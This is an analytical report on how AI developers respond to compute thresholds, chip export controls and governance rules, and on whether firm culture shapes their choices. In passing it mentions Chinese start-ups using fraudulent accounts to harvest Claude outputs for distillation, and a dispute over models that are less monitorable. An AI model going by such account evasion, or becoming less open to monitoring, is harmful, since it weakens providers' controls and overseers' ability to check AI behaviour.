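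The United States introduced its first compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to report their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. The order also provided for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models (Heim, Fist et al., 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By outside estimates, the first models above 10²⁶ FLOP came out only in the following weeks, so the order provides little evidence about how companies respond to a threshold.

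No government is known to have capped training compute, but the United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, when it stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best AI chips. It has since tightened the controls several times and occasionally loosened them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

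The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires a licence for exporting these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

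### What each predicted response depends on

People most often predict that developers will respond by training more efficiently. A model's capability depends roughly on the compute used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses that compute. Suppose a developer that would have trained with 10²⁷ FLOP is limited to 10²⁶. It would make up the lost factor of ten in about two years if its efficiency tripled every year (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1), or in more than three years if its efficiency only doubled every year.

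Developers improve their efficiency even without limits on compute, because it saves them money. A useful prediction therefore has to say that a limit will make efficiency improve faster than it otherwise would, and whether that happens depends on the type of limit. A cap on the size of single training runs leaves a company with spare chips, which it can use for experiments on better methods. A restriction on chips removes that spare capacity, so experiments have to compete with training and customers for the chips that remain. A cap could therefore speed up efficiency research while a chip restriction slows it down, even if both give engineers the same motive.

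A company has reason to move compute to later training stages if a rule counts only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company gains nothing there by moving compute between stages. The law does not count compute used to run the finished model, so the company could still use more at that point, for example by letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

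Some proposals would deliberately push compute in that direction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making American developers use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and perhaps 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. The Institute for Progress has proposed incentives to move resources towards serving users and building applications, which would take effect if there were dangerous progress in automated AI research. Under either proposal, forecasters should expect companies to look for uses that count as serving customers but also improve the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop developers from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

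Whether companies relocate depends on whether a rule applies by location or by company. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight of cloud providers in one country could drive AI work to countries with weaker rules. A company gains much less by moving if the rule applies based on where its parent is headquartered, as the November 2026 rule does.

Companies stockpile chips when they have warning and cash. A stockpile helps a firm that expects to lose access to new chips, but not a firm under a cap, because the cap forbids using the extra chips for a bigger training run. A capped firm might instead prepare training data and methods to use when the cap ends. The AI Futures Project expects firms to do something similar even under a complete pause on training.

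Lobbying over how compute is counted is most likely while officials are still writing the definitions. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, recommended in 2024 that regulators count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches, meaning versions of a model that the developer trained partway and abandoned. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that this would create loopholes and reward "creative compliance". It proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, except freely available resources made by others and work done only to reduce risks to society.

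Which compute a developer counts can determine whether a law applies. A project might use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final run, 3 × 10²⁵ on abandoned branches and 2 × 10²⁵ on a larger model that helped to teach the final one. The total, 1.3 × 10²⁶, is above the American thresholds, but the final run alone is below them. A developer that counts only the final run isn't necessarily being dishonest, since research for one model often helps several others and no formula divides it neatly among them.

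Participants in a 2023 workshop forecast that a cap on compute would increase the number of firms near the frontier. That would happen only if the cap held back the leaders but not the firms behind them, and if those firms had enough money and skill to reach the cap.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The export controls are the only large case in which capable developers have spent years short of compute. The best evidence that the shortage affected their methods is DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers designed the model so that each piece of text travelled to at most four machines, and they wrote special code to manage the traffic. Both measures worked around the slower connections, which Nvidia had introduced to satisfy the controls,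 so they are hard to explain as ordinary cost-cutting.

The size of the gain is less clear. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost under $6 million. Casper and colleagues used this figure as an example of misleadingly narrow accounting because it left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek later said that turning V3's base model into R1 cost $294,000. If that is a fair guide to the cost of the model V3 learned from, the larger omission was the cost of earlier research and experiments, which DeepSeek had said it was excluding.

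Other developers responded differently, partly because they started with different resources.

| Developer | Chips | Signs of efficient design | Foreign data centres and the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | H800s for V3 | V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time | Reportedly trained in China; waits of over a year for the latest Chinese chips |
| Alibaba | Nvidia chips; also designs its own | One 2025 model needed under a tenth of the chip time of an older one | Reportedly trained in South-East Asia; may scale back expansion |
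| ByteDance | Nvidia chips | — | Reportedly trained in South-East Asia; banks paused a loan for chips in Malaysia |
| Moonshot AI | H800s for Kimi K2 | K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time | Would have to rent from rivals |
| Zhipu | Huawei chips for an image model | GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters at a time | — |
| Tencent | — | — | Expects its next models to take longer |

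Almost all of these companies use sparse models, which activate only a small part of the network for each word, but so do many American developers with plenty of chips. Sparse design is therefore weak evidence that the controls had any effect. The workaround for slow connections is stronger evidence, because a company with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to develop it.

The companies differed more in how they obtained compute. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the 2022 controls, partly for its own trading. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia. In November it reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, while DeepSeek still trained in China. Zhipu, which the United States had put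 on a trade blacklist in January 2025, said a year later that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips, though that is a much easier test than training a leading language model.

Renting compute abroad became important enough to Chinese firms that the United States restricted it. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported an estimate that overseas data centres supplied about 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that this overseas capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Chinese companies were already hurrying to secure more of it before the rule came out, as the stockpiling prediction would suggest.

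Some companies also relied on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another start-up, MiniMax, had used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three and campaigns for tighter export controls, but if its account is even roughly right, some of their apparent efficiency came from training on the answers of models whose developers had more compute. By November, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, American developers and the US government were both clamping down on the methods Chinese companies had relied on.

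The new rule should affect the companies unequally. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", but a company has a reason to tell investors that its competitors are suffering too. An analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, because they had invested early in Chinese data centres and hardware, and Moonshot and MiniMax to be most vulnerable. Alibaba also had money to spend. Its capital spending rose by 60 per cent in the quarter before the rule, to about $7.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

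A forecast that "Chinese developers will switch to domestic chips" therefore leaves out differences between firms. Alibaba can design its own chips, Zhipu had little choice, and DeepSeek has already tried them and had trouble. The switch is also partly a response to China's own government. Beijing has urged companies to use Chinese chips and, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite, withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s to enter from Hong Kong. A forecaster who attributes the whole switch to American controls will overestimate their effect.

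### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the two comparisons measure different gaps, so the second is not evidence that China's lag fell from seven months to four.

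Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, after Zhipu and Moonshot released strong models. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was about 3 per cent and that a wider group of Chinese developers was matching DeepSeek's advances.

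A small gap in test scores can mean a large difference in error rates. If an American model answers 90 per cent of a test correctly and a Chinese model scores 2.7 per cent lower, at about 87.6, the Chinese model makes roughly a quarter more mistakes. A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, although a seven-month lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast.

All of these measurements fit the claim that Chinese developers stayed fairly close with much less compute. They are poor evidence of how much the controls slowed those developers, because nobody observed the same companies without controls. The average lag without the controls might have been two months, or it might still have been seven if talent and data were the real obstacles. Before the controls on remote access, many companies could also rent much of the compute they could not buy.

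The November rule may provide a better test. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that robust enforcement, including action against smuggling and an end to H200 licences, would double the United States' advantage in available compute in 2027, from six times as much to twelve times. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between strict and loose controls is more likely. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, relayed a CNBC report that the gap in model performance could widen through 2027.

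A forecaster could ask whether the average Chinese lag on Epoch's index will exceed seven months in 2027 if the rule stays in force all year, and whether it will if the government withdraws the rule by March. The lag will probably respond slowly. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, and developers will have done much of the training for models released early in 2027 before that deadline.

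### Do developers stay below thresholds on purpose?

French labour law shows how strongly firms can respond to a threshold. A French firm that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, which have included profit-sharing and more demanding redundancy procedures. Using data from the French statistics institute INSEE, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2011) counted about 1,600 firms with 49 employees in 2006 and only about 600 with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

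Some firms that reported just under 50 employees had probably changed how they counted their staff more than how many people they employed. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found a much smaller drop in the number of firms at 50 employees in payroll records than in firms' tax returns. For AI, this suggests checking whether a developer near a compute threshold trained a smaller model or counted its compute differently.

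No public evidence shows a frontier developer doing either to avoid a legal threshold. That is only weakly reassuring, because most leading American developers no longer publish their training compute. Clustering would also be harder to detect than in France, where thousands of firms are near the limit. About a dozen frontier developers each release a few large models a year, so a chart would not reveal it if two or three of them deliberately stayed just below 10²⁶ FLOP.

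Developers can also have reasons unrelated to regulation for staying below a threshold. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and for Moonshot's Kimi K2 about 3 × 10²⁴. Both are well under Europe's threshold of 10²⁵, but a shortage of chips is a better explanation for this than European law. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from later training stages. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the American reporting rule had ended and before California's law had passed, so OpenAI would have gained nothing by avoiding a threshold of 10²⁶.

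The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not seem to have discouraged large models either. Outside estimates put more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, although it has resisted European rules in other ways. Training a smaller model would cost a leading developer far more in lost customers than the paperwork does. A company that trains smaller models anyway gives up less by staying under the threshold, so clustering just below it is more likely among developers behind the leaders.

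The chip supplier Nvidia is the clearest example of a company designing to a compute limit. After the 2022 controls, it sold China the A800 and H800, whose chip-to-chip connections were slow enough to stay within the rules. When the United States changed the rules in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400. Exceeding the limit meant losing a market, which is a much stronger incentive to stay under it than having to file an extra report.

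### From Chinese developers to a cap on American ones

The Chinese record is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google would respond to a cap, because no leading American developer has ever faced one. The closest parallels are Anthropic's voluntary delays. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but postponed this until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months.

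Anthropic's delay is longer than OpenAI's pause in August, and no safety or security incident caused it. It is therefore evidence against the prediction that no leading developer will voluntarily slow down for long, though the strength of that evidence depends on whether six weeks counts as long. The delay provides little evidence about how developers would respond to a compulsory cap. Anthropic chose the length itself and could end the delay if a rival pulled ahead, so it had less reason to look for workarounds than it would under a cap.

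Export controls also set one government against another. Chinese developers can usually count on their government's support when they look for alternatives to American chips, and the US government has limited power to inspect those developers. An American company that evaded a US cap on compute would face auditors, whistleblowers and prosecutors. Relocation and evasion should therefore be less common under an enforced domestic cap than under export controls.

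A common cap would also change how developers compete. A Chinese developer that falls behind because of export controls has to catch up with American rivals that keep growing, so it has a strong reason to try everything at once. Under a common cap, those rivals would stop growing too. This could reduce the pressure on everyone, or it could intensify efficiency research, because better methods would be one of the few remaining ways to get ahead. We can't tell from the Chinese case which effect would be larger.

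A common cap would not affect American developers equally either. A ceiling on training runs would restrict the companies about to exceed it and leave the others room to catch up. A requirement to use 70 per cent of compute for outside customers would be easier to meet for a company with more demand than it can serve than for one with large data centres and few users, which might have to leave chips idle. Each company would know in advance which version of a rule would hurt its rivals most, and would probably lobby for that one. The AI Futures Project argues that a compute rule would apply to all frontier companies equally and give a government no way to single one out, but that is true only of the rule's wording.

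American developers would also compare themselves with Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks Congress for speed limits but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If other American executives think the same way, their support for a cap will depend on how well the export controls are working, so forecasters who predict either one should state what they assume about the other.

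## Judging how much a firm's culture and internal agreement matter

Money, chips and legal exposure explain much, but not all, of how developers respond to governance measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar legal forms and businesses, and both spent part of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public, but they took opposite sides on independent reviews in Massachusetts. One possible reason is culture, the beliefs and habits that people in a company share. Another is internal agreement, how far a company's leaders, staff and owners hold the same view of risk and regulation. People who study AI companies disagree about whether forecasters should spend time on either.

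### The argument that only profit-seekers stay at the frontier

Few developers can pay for frontier models out of their own earnings, so most depend on investors for money and on cloud companies for chips. An investor who suspects that a developer would shelve a finished model on principle can fund a rival instead. The developer then falls behind and loses its influence over how the technology develops. Leaders who care about safety know this, so they too have a reason to put growth first. On this view, unusual charters, independent boards and safety frameworks last only while they put the company at little disadvantage. A company's policy staff may sincerely want regulation, but their employer will not keep supporting proposals that damage its business.

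The economist Armen Alchian made a general version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Even if firms don't aim at maximum profit, competition removes those that lose money, so the survivors look as if they had aimed at it. If this is true of AI developers, a forecaster can ignore what executives believe and work out which choices are profitable.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers can respond similarly despite their differences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, and the Future of Life Institute found that all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. These companies have different owners and very different reputations, but they ended up with similar policies.

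But selection works by eliminating firms, and so far it has eliminated few leading AI developers. Any pressure towards profit must therefore come mostly from leaders who fear elimination, and some may fear it less than others. Two firms that seek only profit could also respond differently to the same law. A company that sells to banks and hospitals may gain from looking careful, while one that sells to teenagers may gain more from being first. A difference between firms is therefore not enough to show that culture matters.

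### The argument that leaders and staff decide

The opposite view starts from how few people make the decisions. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders. Investors have competed to fund the leading start-ups, which has let founders set unusual terms. Few researchers know how to run a frontier training project, and those who do can take their knowledge elsewhere. Anthropic exists because a group of OpenAI employees left in 2020 and 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Laws such as SB 53 also leave companies to choose most of what they promise, so those promises depend on somebody's opinion.

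Those who think a firm's culture matters can point to decisions that cost firms money. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and publishing principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

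A leader's stated beliefs can still be a poor guide to the firm's practice. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, founded xAI the same year, and later backed SB 1047. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A forecast based on Musk's warnings would have been badly wrong about xAI's practice, though right about his position on the bill.

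### What research on other regulated firms found

Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of firm in *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984). An amoral calculator breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. A political citizen generally obeys the law but resists rules that its managers think are unreasonable. An incompetent firm intends to comply but fails because nobody understood the rule or checked that staff were following it. Kagan and Scholz thought regulators should police amoral calculators, negotiate with political citizens, and advise incompetent firms.

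The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex shows why distinguishing between the causes of a breach is useful but difficult. If there was a breach, OpenAI may have picked a reading that allowed an earlier release, thought the safeguards pointless for this model, or simply drafted the relevant sentence badly. An outsider would see the same conduct in each case. But forecasts of the company's future conduct depend on the cause, because a larger fine would deter a company that weighs penalties against benefits but do little to change one that can't keep track of its own rules.

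In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike: pressure from governments and others on whom they depend, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and the shared norms of a profession. Each can operate even when conformity is not profitable. The spread of safety frameworks among AI developers fits this account quite well. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months, and California later made them compulsory. Researchers also carry norms from one company to another. So when developers converge, a forecaster should not assume that profit is the reason.

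The best test of how much management culture matters compared with other pressures is *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), in which Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton compared 14 pulp mills in British Columbia, Australia, New Zealand and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They chose eight mills only for their location, three for an excellent reputation, two for an average or poor one, and one because its owner ran two others in the sample. They collected figures on three measures of water pollution in 1998 and 1999: organic matter that uses up oxygen, suspended solids, and chlorinated compounds. Some mills could not supply all three.

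They also interviewed managers and sorted the mills into five management styles: environmental laggards, reluctant compliers, committed compliers, environmental strategists and true believers. They classified the mills by how actively managers looked for environmental problems, how they responded to regulators and neighbours, and how far they had built environmental work into daily routines. The researchers developed these measures before analysing the pollution figures, so that a clean record would not bias their view of a mill's managers.

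None of the 14 mills was a laggard. The nine whose permits the researchers could compare released, on average, 38 per cent of the organic matter and 36 per cent of the solids that the law allowed. This is strong evidence against the idea that firms do only what the law requires, at least in this industry. The mills still differed a lot, with the three cleanest releasing 23 per cent as much organic matter as the three dirtiest.

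Legal pressure did not explain the remaining gap. American regulators punished violations more often than other regulators did, but American mills were as likely to be in the bottom half of the sample as in the top half. Kagan and colleagues concluded that some mills went further because of their management style and "social licence" pressure, the demands of local communities and environmental activists.

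Economic pressure affected pollution after a delay. The current finances of a mill's parent company did not predict its pollution, but mills whose parents had been more profitable in the early 1990s generally polluted less at the end of the decade. Those early profits also correlated with a more ambitious management style (0.62). Part of what looks like culture may therefore result from having had money to spend earlier, though 14 mills are too few to separate the two with much confidence. Regulation had also driven most of the improvement over the previous decades in every jurisdiction, but its effect would seem negligible if judged only by the differences that remained in 1998.

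British Columbia had ordered its mills to eliminate chlorinated compounds by the end of 2002. The mills already performed similarly on that pollutant but varied widely on the other two measures. A precise requirement with a deadline seems to have reduced the influence of managers' attitudes, which is especially useful to know when predicting responses to AI laws.

The same researchers got different results in other industries. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) found that the threat of punishment worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones, and that most chemical companies with a reputation to protect went well beyond what the law required. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) found that good intentions and outside pressure had limited effect in trucking, where many small firms compete hard on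 price. Frontier developers resemble chemical companies in size and visibility, but some compete more like trucking firms.

### Three models of one decision

A forecaster who considers a company's internal workings needs a way to turn them into a prediction. The political scientist Graham Allison offered one in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which uses three models to explain the same events in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the rational-actor model, a government acts like one person choosing the best means to a goal. In the organisational model, its actions are the output of routines. Soviet crews, for example, built the missile sites in Cuba much as they built them at home, without camouflage, which helped American spy planes find them. In the bargaining model, decisions result from contests between officials with different jobs and interests, and none of them may have wanted the outcome.

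If the Massachusetts bill became law, leading developers' AI models would be independently reviewed. The three models of firm behavior lead to different predictions about how a developer with an important release coming up would respond.

| Model | What to look at | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Cost of delay, fines, reputation | The company postpones the release only if breaking the law would cost more | It accepts a long delay when a breach would cost little |
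| Routines | Existing tests, documents and release schedules | The company gives reviewers what it already produces for its own reports, and its first review is the least useful | It builds a new process before the first review |
| Internal bargaining | Which team runs the reviews and whom it reports to | Reviewers get more access if the safety team is in charge than if the legal team is, and access changes when people leave | Access stays the same after the team's leaders change |

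The rational-actor prediction that a company will wait to release its model depends on more than the fine. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million, the largest fine in the bill, in less than an hour. If only the fine mattered, such a company would release its model on time and pay. To predict that it will wait, a forecaster has to put a value on its reputation and on the chance of a harsher law, and different executives would probably give different values. The result therefore depends on who makes the calculation, which is the subject of the bargaining model.

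The models can also each be right about a different stage. Bargaining may determine whether a company opposes the bill, a calculation may determine whether it obeys, and routines may determine what the reviewers receive. Outsiders have much better evidence for some of these processes than for others. Prices, fines and release dates are public, but outsiders have to infer the balance of power between a company's safety team and its product team from indirect signs.

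### Board conflicts and legal form

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors had left the board.

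Both sides of the argument about culture can cite this case. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft, a large investor with money and chips to offer, helped to defeat the board. But Microsoft's offer worked only because the staff were willing to accept it.

The letter is also weaker evidence of internal agreement than it looks. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter after voting for the dismissal, and left OpenAI six months later. More than nine in ten employees wanted Altman back, but they may not have agreed about risk or regulation. Conflicts like this are rare, and the participants usually have legal reasons to say little about the cause.

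A company's legal form is easier to observe than its culture, because it is public and seldom changes. It shows who may overrule whom, but not whether anyone would dare to. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court over it. Nonprofit control survived mainly because officials outside the company could enforce it. Forecasters should therefore ask who could sue if a company ignored its charter.

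In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. It urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent. The panel assessed formal powers and track records, so Anthropic's B does not measure how its staff would behave in a dispute with their leaders.

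### Open letters and staff surveys

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, so their signatures are good evidence of what they believed. Former employees risked less by signing. But the letter was a poor guide to the companies' behaviour. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill, and the signatories were a small share of the staff at the five companies.

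The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had many more signatures (1,171), but its signatories asked for less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Employees took little risk by adding their names to their bosses', so the letter is better evidence of agreement within Anthropic and OpenAI than of staff pressure on them.

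The statement also includes a version of the selection argument, that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". More than a thousand insiders apparently worried about the pace of AI and believed their own employer could not do much about it alone. A forecaster would have been wrong to take the signatures as a sign that these companies would slow down by themselves.

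Unlike letters, surveys also count people who would never sign anything. In a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, 91 per cent of its staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, gave the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

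That is a remarkable amount of agreement, but it concerns what AI will be able to do. People who expect rapid progress may want strict regulation because of the dangers, or light regulation because of the benefits. Anthropic also surveyed its own staff and chose what to publish. Without answers to the same questions from employees of OpenAI or Google, nobody can tell whether 91 per cent is particular to Anthropic or typical of the industry. A survey asking staff at several developers whether they would support a particular bill would be far more useful for predicting responses to governance, especially if an outside organisation ran it.

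### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September 2026. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

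Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees of AI developers worried more the more senior they were. Resigning requires a sacrifice, and a current employee who agrees in public takes a risk too, so their testimony, though it comes from only three people, is better evidence than an open letter that the chief executive has signed.

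If Coxon was right, the two companies were behaving alike despite their different cultures, and Anthropic's staff raced because of what they believed about safety. This is a problem for anyone who expects concern about risk to lead to restraint. People who think that AI could be catastrophic, and that they are the best people to build it, have a reason to go faster.

The resignation may have somewhat influenced Anthropic's public position, since Amodei called for a slower pace within days. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew again when the chief executives spoke. But the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people inside and outside the companies, and Amodei had already signed the July letter, so the timing alone can't separate the resignation's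 effect from that of earlier events.

Counting resignations is also misleading. If 1 per cent of staff are deeply unhappy, a company of 5,000 has 50 potential public critics and a company of 500 has five. Firms also have different rules about speaking out. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. So if Meta's staff made few complaints, that would be weak evidence that they agree with its leaders.

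Dismissals are even harder to interpret, because the two sides usually disagree about the reason and the employer keeps most of the evidence. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

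In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said she had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she said, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed.

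Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation, so the company could sincerely have seen a breach where they saw normal practice. In Kagan and Scholz's terms, this would be closer to incompetence than to calculation. But OpenAI had reason to control what outsiders learned, and the researchers had reason to defend their reputations. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the evidence from the investigation.

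The letter can still help a forecaster because it contains warnings that can be checked later. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much more limited access. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors, so it had not ended that work, but it offered less access than Altman had promised. The dismissals may not have caused this, since both may have resulted from whatever had already made OpenAI more protective of its information. Even so, a forecaster who lowered the odds of full access after reading the letter would have done better than one who relied on Altman's promise.

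### Companies that reversed themselves

Several companies have reversed their positions under the same leaders. If culture determined how companies respond, such reversals should be rare, because culture usually changes slowly. Amodei led Anthropic both when it promised to pause and when it dropped the promise, and Altman led OpenAI both when it lobbied against SB 53 and when it asked for a stronger version. Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive when the company ruled out AI weapons in 2018 and when it removed that pledge in February 2025.

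Someone who thinks culture matters could reply that Google's staff had changed, or at least had lost bargaining power. Employees were in a strong position in 2018, but by the time the company dropped the pledge, it had cut about 12,000 jobs and, in April 2024, had dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the original claim about culture, because staff may have disliked military work as much as before and had less power to prevent it.

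Culture better explains where companies refuse to go further. Anthropic gave up its general ban on military use, as its rivals did, but refused unrestricted use even when that meant losing a contract. A forecaster who relied on competitive pressure alone would have predicted the end of the ban but not the refusal. One who relied on Anthropic's reputation might have predicted only the refusal. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's index still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", despite its remaining limits.

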